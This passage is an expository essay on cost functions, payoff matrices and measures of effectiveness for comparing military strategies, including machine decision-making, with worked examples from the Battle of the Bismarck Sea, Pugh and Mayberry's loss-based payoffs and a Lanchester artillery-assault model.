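# Cost functions and metrics for comparing strategies in autonomous military decision-making

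## What a cost function does in a military decision

A cost function assigns a number to every possible outcome of a decision, and the decision-maker tries to make that number as low as possible. When high numbers are good, writers call the function a payoff or an objective instead, and the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. In military planning, the outcomes might include holding a bridge, losing a squadron or being delayed by a week, and the decision is between courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff presents to a commander. For most of history, commanders have made such decisions without writing down a number. Armed forces now give parts of the job to software, which needs the numbers. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, reported that the US Army was already using machine learning to choose which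 weapon should fire at a target that an overhead sensor had found.

The subject draws on operations research (the mathematical study of how to run military and industrial operations), game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses) and, more recently, machine learning. A machine that picks between plans needs a number for how good each outcome is. An analyst comparing strategies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation that may arise, also needs a number, though not necessarily the same one. Both numbers are hard to define because war aims are political, a sunk ship and a dead bystander have no common unit, the enemy changes its behaviour in response, and there is seldom a correct answer to check the choice against afterwards.

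### The four steps of a choice

DeWees and colleagues, three US Air Force officers, divide any decision to use force into four steps. The decision-maker lists the alternatives, defines the possible results of each, estimates how likely each result is under each alternative, and says how much she values each result. Their example is a fighter pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile system. She can attack from long range, which is safer, or from close in, which is more likely to succeed. Either way there are four possible results, because she may or may not destroy the system and may or may not survive.

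The arithmetic that joins the steps is expected utility. A utility is a number for how much a result is worth to the decision-maker. The expected utility of an alternative is the average of the utilities of its results, with each result weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an alternative, o stands for each possible result, P(o | a) is the probability of result o if she chooses a, and U(o) is the utility of that result. The rule is to choose the alternative with the highest EU. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

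| Result | Close attack | Long-range attack |
|---|---|---|
| Missile system destroyed, pilot survives | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Missile system destroyed, pilot dies | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Missile system intact, pilot survives | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Missile system intact, pilot dies | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Suppose that destroying the missile system adds 100 points and losing the pilot subtracts L points. The close attack succeeds with probability 0.80 and kills the pilot with probability 0.10, so its expected utility is 80 − 0.10L. The long-range attack's expected utility is 50 − 0.01L. The two are equal when L is about 333. At L = 200, the close attack has the higher expected utility, 60 to 48. At L = 500, the long-range attack does, 45 to 30. The ranking changes only because of L, the value in the fourth step, since the aircraft, the missile and the odds are the same in both cases.

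Human pilots do not work this way, and DeWees and colleagues think it unreasonable to ask them to do so in a cockpit. The pilot who goes in close has in effect valued her life at less than 333 points, but she doesn't need to know that. A commander can likewise pick a plan and explain it in words without stating the rate at which he trades lives for objectives, and he may not be able to state it if asked. A machine ranks alternatives by comparing numbers, so it needs a U(o) for each result. A program that counts only destroyed missile systems has in effect set L to zero, and with the probabilities above it will send the pilot in close every time.

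DeWees and colleagues propose that algorithms take over the first three steps, with occasional human input, while people keep the fourth, entering their values in advance where a system has to act at machine speed. They caution that a choice that is rational in this sense may be neither ethical nor successful, since the formula applies whatever values people enter. They also claim that subordinates, and perhaps machines, could act on a commander's written trade-offs in her absence, and would follow her values more closely than they could under the most careful rules of engagement. That can hold only as far as the written numbers still match her values in situations she did not consider when she wrote them, and their own example shows how easily the two can diverge.

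### What a table of points assumes

DeWees and colleagues suggest that a commander might give 1,000 points to the destruction of an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to the loss of a fighter jet. An attack that destroys one carrier and loses no fighters then scores 1,000. An attack that destroys two carriers and loses two fighters also scores 1,000 (2,000 − 1,000). If the points reflect her values, she should not care which of the two happens. If she does care, an algorithm that uses the points will make choices she would not have made. They propose adjusting the points in that case.

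Written as a formula, with c for carriers destroyed and f for fighters lost, the commander's utility is

U = 1,000c − 500f

This is a linear function, and some of what it assumes will survive any adjustment of the two numbers.

In this cost function, one carrier is always worth two fighters, whatever losses have already occurred. The loss of the thirtieth fighter counts the same as the loss of the first, even if it was the last one left to defend the fleet, and destroying an enemy's only carrier scores the same as destroying one of six. The ratio itself is also odd. Destroying a carrier while losing three fighters scores −500, which is worse than not attacking, yet it is hard to imagine a naval commander declining that exchange. A different ratio could fix this, but it would still apply however many carriers and fighters remained.

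Scoring each destroyed carrier at a fixed 1,000 points also assumes indifference to risk. Suppose one plan is certain to destroy one carrier, another has an even chance of destroying two or none, and neither loses any fighters. The certain plan scores 1,000, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 0, also 1,000. The two would tie at any other fixed value per carrier. Yet a commander whose landing can go ahead once a single carrier is out of action would want the certain plan, and a commander whose landing will fail unless both are gone would take the gamble. To express either preference, the utility function must value the second carrier differently from the first. If destroying one carrier is worth 1,000 and destroying both is worth 1,400, the gamble's expected utility is only 700. If destroying both is worth 3,000, it is 1,500.

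A standard way to find the bend in the curve is to ask the commander what chance of destroying both carriers, with nothing gained otherwise, would be exactly as good to her as destroying one for certain. If she answers 0.7, one carrier is worth 0.7 times as much as two. Similarly, DeWees and colleagues suggest that developers help decision-makers refine their values by giving them hypothetical but realistic choices. The work grows quickly because each kind of gain and loss needs its own curve, and the curves may depend on one another. A straight line approximates most curves well enough over a small range, which is a fair reason to use simple points when only a few aircraft are at stake, but a poor one when an algorithm will apply the same points to a whole campaign.

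### The payoff matrix and the Battle of the Bismarck Sea

The pilot's probabilities came from the behaviour of missiles and aircraft. A probability is harder to justify when the result depends on an enemy commander's decision, because the commander is also reasoning about his opponent's choice. Game theory offers a way to choose without assigning a probability to the commander's decision.

The simplest military application of a cost function is the zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, compares it to the pot in a poker game. Because one number gives the result of each outcome for both sides, a single payoff matrix can represent the whole contest. Each row is a friendly course of action, each column is an enemy course of action, and each cell holds a payoff that the friendly side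 wants high and the enemy wants low.

*Military Decision and Game Theory* (Haywood, 1954) analysed two Second World War battle decisions in these terms. The better known is the Battle of the Bismarck Sea, in March 1943. A Japanese convoy was to carry troops from Rabaul, on the island of New Britain, to Lae, on the coast of New Guinea. It could pass north or south of New Britain, and the Allied air commander, General George Kenney, could concentrate his search on either side. The payoff is the number of days the Allies could bomb the convoy. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016), a classroom exercise, gives the facts that determine it. The voyage took three days by either route. Bad weather would hide the ships for the whole first day in the north, while the southern route was clear. If the Allies concentrated on the wrong side, they would lose a further day repositioning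 their aircraft.

| | Convoy sails north | Convoy sails south |
|---|---|---|
| Search north | 2 | 2 |
| Search south | 1 | 3 |

Each figure is three days minus the days the Allies lose. If both sides go north, the Allies lose one day to weather. If the Allies search north and the convoy sails south, they lose one day to repositioning. If they search south and the convoy sails north, they lose a day to each and have one left, assuming the aircraft cannot start moving until the weather clears and someone sights the ships. If both sides go south, the Allies keep all three days.

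The maximin rule is to choose the strategy whose worst result is best. Searching north yields at least two days and searching south at least one, so the rule favors searching north. The Japanese commander wants as few days as possible. He faces at most two days on the northern route and three on the southern, so he also goes north. Both guarantees are two days, which is the value of the game, and neither commander can do better by changing his choice alone.

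Bainbridge reaches the same conclusion by a less reliable method. He adds up each row, gets four days for both, and concludes that the table gives the Americans no best choice until they have worked out what the convoy will do. Adding up a row amounts to treating the two enemy routes as equally likely. Maximin selects north directly, without that assumption.

US doctrine, as Haywood described it, already worked much like maximin. Under it, a commander was to select the course of action with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy was capable of doing. Haywood called this conservative and saw game theory as a way to analyse the risk of acting instead on an estimate of what the enemy intends. In this battle, let q be the probability that the convoy sails north. Searching north yields two days either way. Searching south yields an expected q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q days, which is more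 than two only when q is below one half.

The case may not fit the theory well. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, published more than thirty years after Haywood's article, argues that facts disclosed long after 1954 bear on the core of his paper. Kenney's choice of north also doesn't show by itself which rule he followed. North is the maximin strategy, but it is also the best response (the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent) to a convoy known to be taking the northern route, and the better choice for anyone who thinks that route more likely than not.

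A day of bombing is also only a proxy for what the Allies wanted. *Battle of the Bismarck Sea*, a chapter of the official US air history of the war, reports that on 2 March only heavy bombers could reach the convoy, and they sank one transport. On 3 March it was within range of almost everything the Allies could fly, and a coordinated attack that morning sank or crippled most of the convoy. By the next morning, after the Allies had finished off the crippled ships, twelve of the sixteen ships had sunk. The losses, one ship for the first day and eleven for the second, fit poorly with Bainbridge's assumption that damage grows in proportion to the time under attack.

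The maximin solution is the same for any payoff that rises with the days of bombing, because searching north still has the better worst case. Kenney could therefore count days or ships and arrive at the same plan. Maximin uses only the order of the payoffs, but a choice based on the probability q that the enemy takes the northern route also depends on the size of the differences between them. Suppose that one day of bombing sinks one ship, two days sink twelve and three days sink thirteen. Searching south then yields an expected 13 − 12q ships, against a certain twelve for searching north, so it is the better choice only if q is below one in twelve. When the payoff is counted in days, the threshold is one half.

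Days of bombing also leave out Allied losses, which would bear on the choice if one route were more dangerous to attack than the other. The Allies lost five aircraft, four in combat and one in a landing accident. Kenney had committed nearly all his available strength against a single convoy and might have found it hard to do so again soon. Japan never again risked large ships on the run to Lae, and its troops there had to depend on submarines, barges and aircraft. This was the largest consequence of the battle, and the matrix omits it. The matrix's two columns are also a simplification, because Allied intelligence had raised the possibility of a landing at Madang, farther up the coast. The bomber command drew up separate plans for the convoy splitting up and for all of it going to Madang.

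Solving such a matrix takes a few minutes. Cantwell, a US Army officer writing half a century after Haywood, found that filling it in was still the hard part. Each cell holds a number for what he and Haywood call the military worth of an encounter, and Army doctrine had no method for determining it.

### Choosing by a number and judging by one

Haywood's analysis uses the number of days of bombing to select a plan. A number can also be used to compare strategies or decisions after the fact, and it is then called a metric, whether or not any agent acted on it.

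A cost function that drives an agent has to assign a value beforehand to every outcome the agent might consider, including the great majority that never happen. The agent must be able to compute it in the time available, and it must rank all the alternatives in a single order. An analyst looking back can use several metrics side by side and wait for better evidence. On 7 March 1943 Allied headquarters announced the destruction of a convoy of 22 ships. That summer a historical office in Washington worked through the records, including captured Japanese documents, and found proof of no more than sixteen ships in the convoy. Headquarters kept its original figure. A machine that had to adjust its tactics the following week, using ships sunk as its measure of success, would have had only the inflated count. An agent may also find ways to improve its score that its designers never wanted, a hazard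 most familiar from learning agents and their reward functions.

Military analysts also divide metrics by what they describe. A measure of performance shows how well a unit or system carries out its task. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the action is achieving its purpose. *Measures of Effectiveness* (Campbell, 2004), a literature survey for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, sets out a hierarchy that Moffat and colleagues took from NATO guidance on command and control. The lowest level is the physical properties of a system. These feed measures of performance, which concern the system's internal structure and behaviour. Measures of performance feed measures of effectiveness, which concern its impact on the operation. The last level, measures of force effectiveness, concerns how far the force as a whole meets its objectives. For a bomber squadron, the four levels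 might be the range of the aircraft, the share of bombs that hit, whether the convoy turned back, and whether the enemy could still hold the coast. Campbell finds the ordering sensible but asks what argument there is against a different one, and reports the view of two other analysts, Green and Johnson, that no theory of measures of effectiveness exists.

Kenney's air forces had attacked another convoy bound for Lae two months before the Bismarck Sea battle. Comparing the two actions shows how the kinds of measure differ. The figures come from *Battle of the Bismarck Sea*, and those for Japanese aircraft are Allied aircrews' claims.

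| | January 1943 | March 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese aircraft claimed destroyed | well over 50 | 50 to 60 |
| Allied aircraft lost | 10 | 5 |
| Ships sunk | at least 2 transports | 12 of 16 |
| Troops who reached Lae | more than 4,000 (estimate) | about 850 |

The first row is a measure of performance for the fighter squadrons, and its values for January and March are too similar to tell the two months apart. The last row is a measure of effectiveness for an air force whose task was to keep reinforcements out. In January the convoy got through, and the Japanese promptly moved against the small Australian garrison inland at Wau. The Allies had to fly in more than 2,000 troops within days to hold the airfield. An analyst who ranked tactics by enemy aircraft claimed destroyed would have seen little reason to change them after January. Kenney's crews spent February rehearsing the low-level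 attacks on shipping that did much of the damage in March.

The same figure can belong to a different level of measure when the purpose changes. If the Allies had been trying that winter to wear down Japanese air strength, the fifty-odd aircraft would have been the measure of effectiveness, and the troops ashore at Lae would have mattered less. The January action counts as a failure because the air forces' stated responsibility, which came from the campaign plan, was to isolate Lae and neighbouring Salamaua.

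## From war aims to a payoff that can be calculated

The campaign plan behind Kenney's task served a wider aim, the unconditional surrender of Japan and its partners, which the Allied leaders had announced in January 1943. That aim alone is not enough to calculate the value of sinking a transport. A government sets a political aim, a theatre commander turns it into a campaign objective, and a staff turns the objective into a score for a single action. A machine that maximises the score will serve the political aim only to the extent that the objective reflects the aim and the score reflects the objective.

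The political aim is often vague or missing. A government may keep its minimum terms secret so that the enemy cannot hold out for them, or word an aim loosely because its allies would not sign anything more exact. Aims also change during a war. In Korea, the United Nations forces first fought to restore the South in 1950, then tried to unify the peninsula, and by the following summer were negotiating a ceasefire near the original border. A score that rewarded every mile of advance would have matched the aim in October 1950 but would have misled a planner a year later.

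Other aims concern what happens after the fighting. Destroying a railway bridge hinders an enemy who is using it, but one's own side may need the bridge next month to feed the district. The staff has to score the bridge without knowing when the enemy's use of it will end and their own will begin.

A tactical score also leaves out parts of the campaign objective. A program that scored only the tonnage of large ships sunk could not have raised its score at Lae after March 1943, although supplies were still getting through by other means.

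Modelling the links is one way to keep them in view. *A game-theoretic methodology integrating weapon and C2 contribution to force effectiveness* (C2 is command and control), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, treats a battle as a hierarchy of two-player zero-sum games that follows the levels of a military command. In a hierarchy of this kind, results at one level can feed into the game above it, but the payoff for the top game still has to come from outside the model.

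### Pugh and Mayberry's proposal

Pugh and Mayberry (1973), in *Theory of Measures of Effectiveness for General-Purpose Military Forces*, tried to supply that payoff. Several studies of which conventional forces a country should buy had run into difficulties, which Pugh and Mayberry traced largely to problems in defining what the forces were for. As a remedy, they proposed a specific zero-sum payoff for comparing combat strategies, and argued for it by analogy with John Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining.

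A zero-sum payoff for war has to be justified, because both sides lose by fighting and both may prefer an early peace to a long war. John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told Thomas Schelling that he had not understood that a conflict could be non-zero-sum until he read Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling recalled the conversation in a preface written twenty years after the book first appeared.

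Nash's theory offers a way from a non-zero-sum war to a zero-sum payoff. He considered two players who would both gain from an agreement but want different terms. Each names a threat, to be carried out if they fail to agree. Let d₁ and d₂ be what the two sides would get if both carried out their threats, and u₁ and u₂ what they would get from an agreement. From a few conditions on what counts as a reasonable bargain, Nash derived that the players will settle on the terms that make the product

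(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

as large as possible. A simplified application to war, built directly on this theory, goes as follows.

1. The war will end in a settlement, and each side's threat is to go on fighting with some combat strategy.
2. The two sides will not pass over terms that both prefer. Among the terms that remain, any improvement for one side is a loss for the other.
3. Suppose that the settlement divides a fixed total S, so that u₁ + u₂ = S. Nash's product is then largest when u₁ = ½(S + d₁ − d₂) and u₂ = ½(S − d₁ + d₂).
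4. Because S is fixed, combat strategies affect the settlement only through d₁ − d₂. Whatever raises this difference by one point moves half a point from the second side to the first. Choosing a combat strategy is therefore a zero-sum game, although the war as a whole is not.
5. If fighting on would bring the two sides nothing but losses, L₁ and L₂, then d₁ − d₂ equals L₂ − L₁, the enemy's losses minus one's own.

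Suppose that the disputed territory is worth 100 points, and that the first side would lose 20 points by fighting on and the second 40. The first side then gets ½(100 − 20 + 40) = 60 points in the settlement. If it finds a more violent strategy that would raise its own losses to 30 and the enemy's to 60, it gets 65. It can therefore get a better settlement by threatening a war that hurts it more, as long as the enemy's losses rise by more than its own.

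The result is a difference because the sides in the example can transfer value one for one. Often each further concession takes more value from the giver than the last and gives less to the receiver. If both sides would also lose far more by fighting on than the stakes are worth, the terms under Nash's formula depend almost entirely on the ratio of L₁ to L₂.

### The loss ratio and the loss difference

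Pugh and Mayberry proposed the loss ratio as the payoff, according to Taylor and Brown (1978), in *An Examination of the Effects of the Criterion Functional*. A criterion functional is the formula that turns the course of a battle into a score. Where forces are of several kinds, each kind's losses may carry a weight. Pugh and Mayberry also put forward the loss difference and called the two "almost equivalent" if the analyst uses the most straightforward estimate of a weighting factor in the difference. Taylor (1977), in *Optimal Commitment of Forces in Some Lanchester-Type Combat Models*, wrote both for the case of one kind of force on each side:

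Loss ratio = (x₀ − x_f) / (y₀ − y_f)

Loss difference = (x₀ − x_f) − (y₀ − y_f)

Here x₀ and y₀ are the friendly and enemy strengths at the start of the battle, and x_f and y_f are their strengths at the end. The friendly side wants either number to be low.

In the bargaining example, the milder strategy leads to 20 friendly and 40 enemy losses, and the more violent one to 30 and 60. The ratio of friendly to enemy losses is one half in both cases, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The loss difference, friendly minus enemy, is −20 for the milder strategy and −30 for the more violent one, so it favors the more violent one. Weighting enemy losses can make the two criteria agree. If the analyst counts each enemy loss as half a friendly one, both strategies score zero and tie again. In general, if the weight equals the loss ratio that a side expects to achieve, the weighted difference is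 negative exactly when a strategy achieves a lower ratio. Taylor found that even then, whether the two criteria agree can depend on what ends the battle.

A ratio is also an awkward payoff for a zero-sum game, because the two sides' ratios do not cancel out. Anderson (1976), in *Antagonistic Games*, observed that defence analysts usually measured strengths and losses as ratios, while builders of game models used differences to keep their games zero-sum. If one side's ratio is 10 to 1, the other's is 1 to 10, or 0.1. If each side has an even chance of either ratio, both average 5.05, so both appear to be winning about five to one.

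Anderson fixed this by changing the scale. In his scheme, a ratio of n to 1 in a side's favour scores n − 1, and a ratio of 1 to n against it scores −(n − 1). A 5-to-1 advantage then scores 4 and a 1-to-5 disadvantage scores −4, so an even chance of the two is worth the same as parity. He considered this more reasonable than averaging the raw ratios, under which a side would give up certain parity for an even chance of 9 to 5 in its favour or 1 to 5 against it. Anderson's scale makes the game zero-sum, but it also implies a particular attitude to risk. A logarithmic scale would also balance 5 to 1 against 1 to 5, but it would value a rise in the ratio from 5 to 10 much less.

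### What the settlement must be like

Battlefield losses can stand in for national values only if the eventual settlement responds to them in the right way. In Nash's theory, rational players reach agreement without carrying out their threats. In a war, the players are already carrying out their threats, and the tanks they have lost are gone whatever terms the governments sign. Past losses should affect the terms only by changing what each side could do, or would suffer, if the war continued. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) describes a revision of bargaining theory by Shapley and Aumann in which threats carry a cost that the players cannot recover, such as money spent on arms. A payoff for combat needs at least that change, since it has to separate a battle's losses from its effect on the next threat.

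How losses affect the terms depends on how the sides divide the prize. O'Neill also summarises a 1968 model by Selten and Mayberry in which two countries build weapons and divide a prize according to each one's share of the total military force. Suppose one side has 1,000 tanks and the other has 500, so the stronger side would receive two-thirds of the prize. If each then loses 250 tanks, the loss ratio is 1 and the loss difference is zero, but the stronger side's share rises to three-quarters because it now has 750 of the remaining 1,000 tanks. Its share would have stayed the same if it had lost two tanks for each enemy tank. With these starting forces, a loss difference tracks small changes in the settlement only if each enemy tank counts twice as much as a friendly one, and that weight changes whenever the ratio of forces does.

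Even with the right weights, losses matter only to the extent that the people who decide on peace respond to them. Eisner's 1968 model of Vietnam War policy, also in O'Neill's survey, had three players: North Vietnam, President Johnson and the American public. In such a game, a ratio of losses that favours the American army need not bring better terms, because the public may care about American deaths and give little weight to enemy ones. Nash's theory can include this, since the public's dislike of casualties could enter L₁. But L₁ would then be a political quantity, and counting military losses would not be enough to calculate it.

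The total at stake, S, must also stay the same across the strategies being compared. If one strategy captures a port intact and another wrecks it, S differs between them, and a payoff based on military losses leaves out the port. There may be no settlement if one side means to destroy the other's government, or if the two sides disagree so widely about how the war would go that no terms look acceptable to both. An opponent whose aims are not the reverse of one's own may not use the same payoff.

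Losses may still be a usable measure for a particular war. Pugh and Mayberry give a reason for using them that an analyst can check, whereas a table of points comes with no such reason. But checking it requires a view of how the war will end, and objectives were hard to define in the first place because that view was missing.

### The value of the forces that survive

A score taken at the end of a battle has to assign some value to the surviving forces, because the war goes on. The planning horizon is the point at which a calculation stops, and the terminal value is the worth it assigns to whatever is left at that point. If the terminal value is zero, a program will use up every reserve before the horizon whenever doing so improves its score.

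Taylor and Brown faced this problem in a model of infantry advancing on enemy positions under artillery cover. Their horizon was the moment when the infantry reached the positions and the guns had to stop firing to avoid hitting their own side. One of their criteria was a weighted average of the force ratios at that moment, which they justified on the grounds that the ratio at the start of close fighting would affect the outcome. The criterion therefore relies on a forecast of fighting that the model leaves out.

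The rule for ending a battle can matter as much as the length of the calculation. Taylor worked through a battle in which the two sides lose troops one for one. The enemy starts with 100, and the battle ends when the friendly side outnumbers the enemy four to one.

| Friendly troops committed | Friendly losses | Enemy survivors | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 83 | 17 | 1 |
| 200 | 67 | 33 | 1 |
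| 300 | 33 | 67 | 1 |

A commander who minimises his own losses will send all 300. He then wins quickly and leaves two-thirds of the enemy alive, which is an excellent result if they surrender but a much worse one if they retreat and fight again. If the battle had ended when the enemy fell to a fixed strength, sending more troops than he needed to win would have brought no advantage. Taylor concluded that the modelling of how conflicts end needed more scientific work.

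Pugh (1973), in the second part of *Theory of Measures of Effectiveness for General-Purpose Military Forces*, derived the value of surviving forces from the objective of the whole campaign. He treated the campaign as a zero-sum game played over several periods, in which the forces left over from one period limit what each side can do in the next. He gave each type of force a shadow value, or shadow price, for each period, which is the amount by which a side's best achievable final result would improve if it had one more unit of that type. Using these values, a commander can plan a single period by adding the immediate gains to the value of the friendly forces that will remain, then subtracting the same items for the enemy.

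A hypothetical two-day war shows how a payoff can be calculated. Each side has 100 aircraft. Each day, an aircraft can either raid a port, which gains one point, or attack enemy airfields, which destroys an average of 0.6 enemy aircraft. The destroyed aircraft have already flown that day, so their loss takes effect the next day. The payoff is one side's points minus the other's, and it may also include a terminal value for aircraft that survive into the peace negotiations.

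The calculation starts on the last day and works backwards. Suppose first that surviving aircraft are worth nothing after the war. On day 2 an aircraft should raid the port for 1 point, so an aircraft available that morning is worth 1 point. On day 1 an airfield attack removes 0.6 enemy aircraft worth 1 point each, a gain of 0.6 points, so the port raid is better at 1 point. If a surviving aircraft instead has a terminal value of 1 point, an aircraft on the morning of day 2 is worth 2 points, one for the port raid and one for surviving. The airfield attack on day 1 then gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, which is more than the port raid gains.

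| | Terminal value 0 | Terminal value 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an aircraft at the start of day 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of an aircraft at the start of day 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Best use on day 1 | raid the port | attack airfields |

Suppose the enemy attacks airfields on day 1 while the friendly side raids the port, and both raid ports on day 2. The friendly side gains 100 points on day 1 and 40 on day 2 with its remaining aircraft, while the enemy gains 100 on day 2. With no terminal value, the friendly side finishes 40 points ahead, and a program using this payoff would report a success. If each surviving aircraft counts for one point, the friendly side finishes 20 points behind, because it has 40 aircraft left and the enemy has 100.

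Pugh found that shadow values grow exponentially as one moves back from the projected end of the war, and the same happens in the example. Before the last day or two, an aircraft's best use is to attack airfields, and its value each morning is 1.6 times its value the next morning. If the terminal value is 1 and the war lasts twelve days, an aircraft is worth about 352 points on the first morning, while a port raid still gains one. According to Pugh, the value of forces at the start of a long war can far outweigh the political and economic values from which it derives. The best initial strategy then consists almost entirely of preserving one's own forces and destroying the enemy's.

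This result gives Pugh and Mayberry's loss-based payoff some of its best support. Early in a long war, a commander who minimises his weighted losses relative to the enemy's may choose much as he would if he knew the political values exactly. In the twelve-day war, he would attack airfields on the first day whether surviving aircraft had a terminal value of 1 or 0. The support is weaker late in the war, when the remaining chances to gain something of direct value matter more. It also depends on the structure of the model. If the enemy can take the capital on the third day, or replace its aircraft faster than they can be destroyed, a large early stock of aircraft may be worth far less.

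The exponential growth also makes the values very sensitive to the date the war ends. In the example, moving the end of a long war by one day changes the initial value of every aircraft by 60 per cent. Pugh thought this sensitivity helped explain why analysts had found it so hard to value general-purpose forces. He suggested that the relative values of different types of force might be steadier, and therefore useful.

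That could happen with a second type of aircraft that is as good as the first at raiding ports, twice as good at attacking airfields, and has the same terminal value of 1. It is worth 1.1 times as much as the first type on the last morning of the war and 1.44 times as much on the morning before. On the first morning of a twelve-day war the ratio is almost exactly 2, and adding another week would hardly change it. A planner who does not know whether the war will last two weeks or three could still use this ratio to decide which type to protect, but deciding whether holding a town is worth ten aircraft requires an absolute value, which depends on the end date.

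### The case against a single payoff

Watts (2017), a former director of the Pentagon's office for program analysis, argues in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* that there is no known general method for choosing the right measure, despite early hopes for operations research, systems analysis and game theory. He thinks the right measure depends on the goals and resources in the particular case, the quality of the data, the politics around the analysis and the time available. He cites James Schlesinger, later US defense secretary, who wrote in 1967 that measures for higher-order problems would always have a subjective element. Watts grants that it may be impossible to prove his claim the way one proves a theorem, and supports it with historical cases.

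In the Second World War, Germany tried to knock Britain out by cutting its supply lines across the Atlantic. The usual measure of this campaign was the tonnage of Allied shipping sunk for each U-boat lost. In November 1942, U-boats in all theatres sank nearly 730,000 tons of shipping and Germany lost 13 U-boats, or about 56,000 tons sunk for each one lost. P. M. S. Blackett, who had organised British operational research, wrote after the war that the Allies feared such shipping losses might make an invasion of Europe impossible in 1943 or even 1944. By most accounts, the Allies had defeated the U-boat threat in the Atlantic by the end of May 1943.

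Watts denies that Germany came close to cutting the supply line, and holds that the loss totals offer little insight into why the Allies prevailed. An advocate of a loss-based payoff could answer that the weights were wrong. A ton of shipping has a low shadow value if the other side can quickly replace it, and Watts himself compares Allied losses with American ship construction. Better weights would have made the November figures less alarming, but they would not have predicted what happened the following May. Most accounts attribute that outcome to advances in anti-submarine warfare and code-breaking, which changed the rate at which each side lost ships from then on.

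If the best criterion differs between a convoy battle, a bombing campaign and the design of a nuclear force, as Watts's cases suggest, then no single formula will serve for all three. But a commander comparing plans for one campaign needs only a payoff for that campaign. Watts does not suggest that she could do without one, because he holds that strategic choices always depend on underlying criteria, whether or not anyone states them.

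Choosing a plan without stating a payoff still implies a judgment about values, as the pilot's close attack did. A commander in the two-day war might refuse to put a number on surviving aircraft and send everything to raid the port on day 1. With a terminal value of T for a surviving aircraft, the airfield attack would have gained 0.6 × (1 + T) points. If he wanted the best result, he must have valued a surviving aircraft at less than two-thirds of a port raid. The US General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, took a related position in a report on quantitative methods in public policy. It saw considerable potential for these methods in applications that rest on "quantified judgment" as well as in those based on scientific fact.

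A choice seldom implies a single number, though. The port raid gives only an upper limit for T, and even that limit depends on what the commander believed about the airfield attack. If he expected each aircraft to destroy 0.4 enemy aircraft instead of 0.6, the same decision is consistent with any terminal value below 1.5. An observer who sees only the order cannot tell whether the commander places little value on surviving aircraft or thinks that airfield attacks rarely work. If the commander writes down both T and his estimate for the airfield attack, his staff can check the estimate against the results of earlier attacks, and his superiors can dispute T.

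## How the choice of measure changes the best plan: a fire-support example

A dispute about payoffs matters only if different payoffs lead to different plans. Taylor and Brown tested whether they do, using their model of an infantry assault under artillery cover. They kept the forces, the weapons and the length of the battle the same, and worked out the best use of the artillery under each of four scoring formulas. Taylor's earlier studies had mostly varied the weights within a single formula.

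### The assault

Two infantry units attack in separate sectors, each against one defended position, and nobody fires from one sector into the other. The attackers' artillery can fire at either position or divide its fire between them. The commander knows how long the infantry's approach will take, and the calculation covers only that period.

The model uses Lanchester equations, named after F. W. Lanchester, who published the first of them in the journal *Engineering* in 1914. They treat the strength of a force as a quantity that falls continuously, at a rate that depends on the numbers still fighting. In sector 1 the equations are

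dx₁/dt = −a₁y₁

dy₁/dt = −φc₁y₁

Here x₁ is the number of attackers, y₁ is the number of defenders, and dx₁/dt and dy₁/dt are their rates of change. Each defender puts a₁ attackers out of action per unit of time. The share of the artillery firing at position 1 is φ, and c₁ is the effectiveness of that fire. Sector 2 has the same equations with its own coefficients and the remaining share of the artillery, 1 − φ.

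The attackers' losses depend on how many defenders are shooting, not on how many attackers there are. Analysts call this square-law attrition. It applies best when finding the next target takes almost no time, as when infantry advance on a prepared position. The defenders' losses are proportional to their own number, because the gunners fire into an area without seeing what they hit, and the same shells hit fewer men when fewer are there. Analysts call this linear-law attrition, in which losses depend on the product of firers and targets.

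### Four scores for the same battle

All four scores use the numbers at the moment the infantry reach the positions. For each sector, v is the worth of an attacker, w is the worth of a defender, and α is the sector's importance.

- Sum of force ratios: α₁x₁/y₁ + α₂x₂/y₂
- Survivor difference: (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) − (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂)
- Survivor ratio: (v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) / (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂)
- Loss ratio: the worth of the attackers lost divided by the worth of the defenders lost, which the commander wants low

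The sum of force ratios measures each sector separately. Taylor and Brown associate it with a breakthrough, in which the attacker overpowers the defence at one place and sends reinforcements through the gap. They associate the other three scores with attrition, the wearing down of the enemy as a whole. No reinforcements arrive during the approach, so maximising the survivor difference is the same as minimising the loss difference, one of the two payoffs that Pugh and Mayberry proposed.

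The best plan under the sum of force ratios puts all the artillery on one position from start to finish, but the best plan under the three attrition scores may divide the fire.

### A numerical case

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Each sector has 100 attackers and 60 defenders, and the approach takes one hour. Each defender puts attackers out of action at a rate of 0.5 an hour (a = 0.5). The artillery's effectiveness is c = 1, so an hour of fire from all the guns would reduce a position to about 37 per cent of its strength. All weights are 1.

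If all the guns fire at position 1, it ends the hour with 60e⁻¹ = 22.1 defenders. It has lost 37.9, and the attackers there lose half that number, 19.0, because a/c is one half. Position 2 keeps its 60 defenders, who put 30 attackers out of action. If the guns divide their fire evenly, each position ends with 60e^(−0.5) = 36.4 defenders, and each attacking unit loses 23.6 attackers.

| | All fire on position 1 | Even split |
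|---|---|---|
| Attackers left (sector 1, sector 2) | 81.0, 70.0 | 76.4, 76.4 |
| Defenders left (sector 1, sector 2) | 22.1, 60.0 | 36.4, 36.4 |
| Sum of force ratios | 4.84 | 4.20 |
| Survivor difference | 69.0 | 80.0 |
| Survivor ratio | 1.84 | 2.10 |
| Loss ratio (low is good) | 1.29 | 1.00 |

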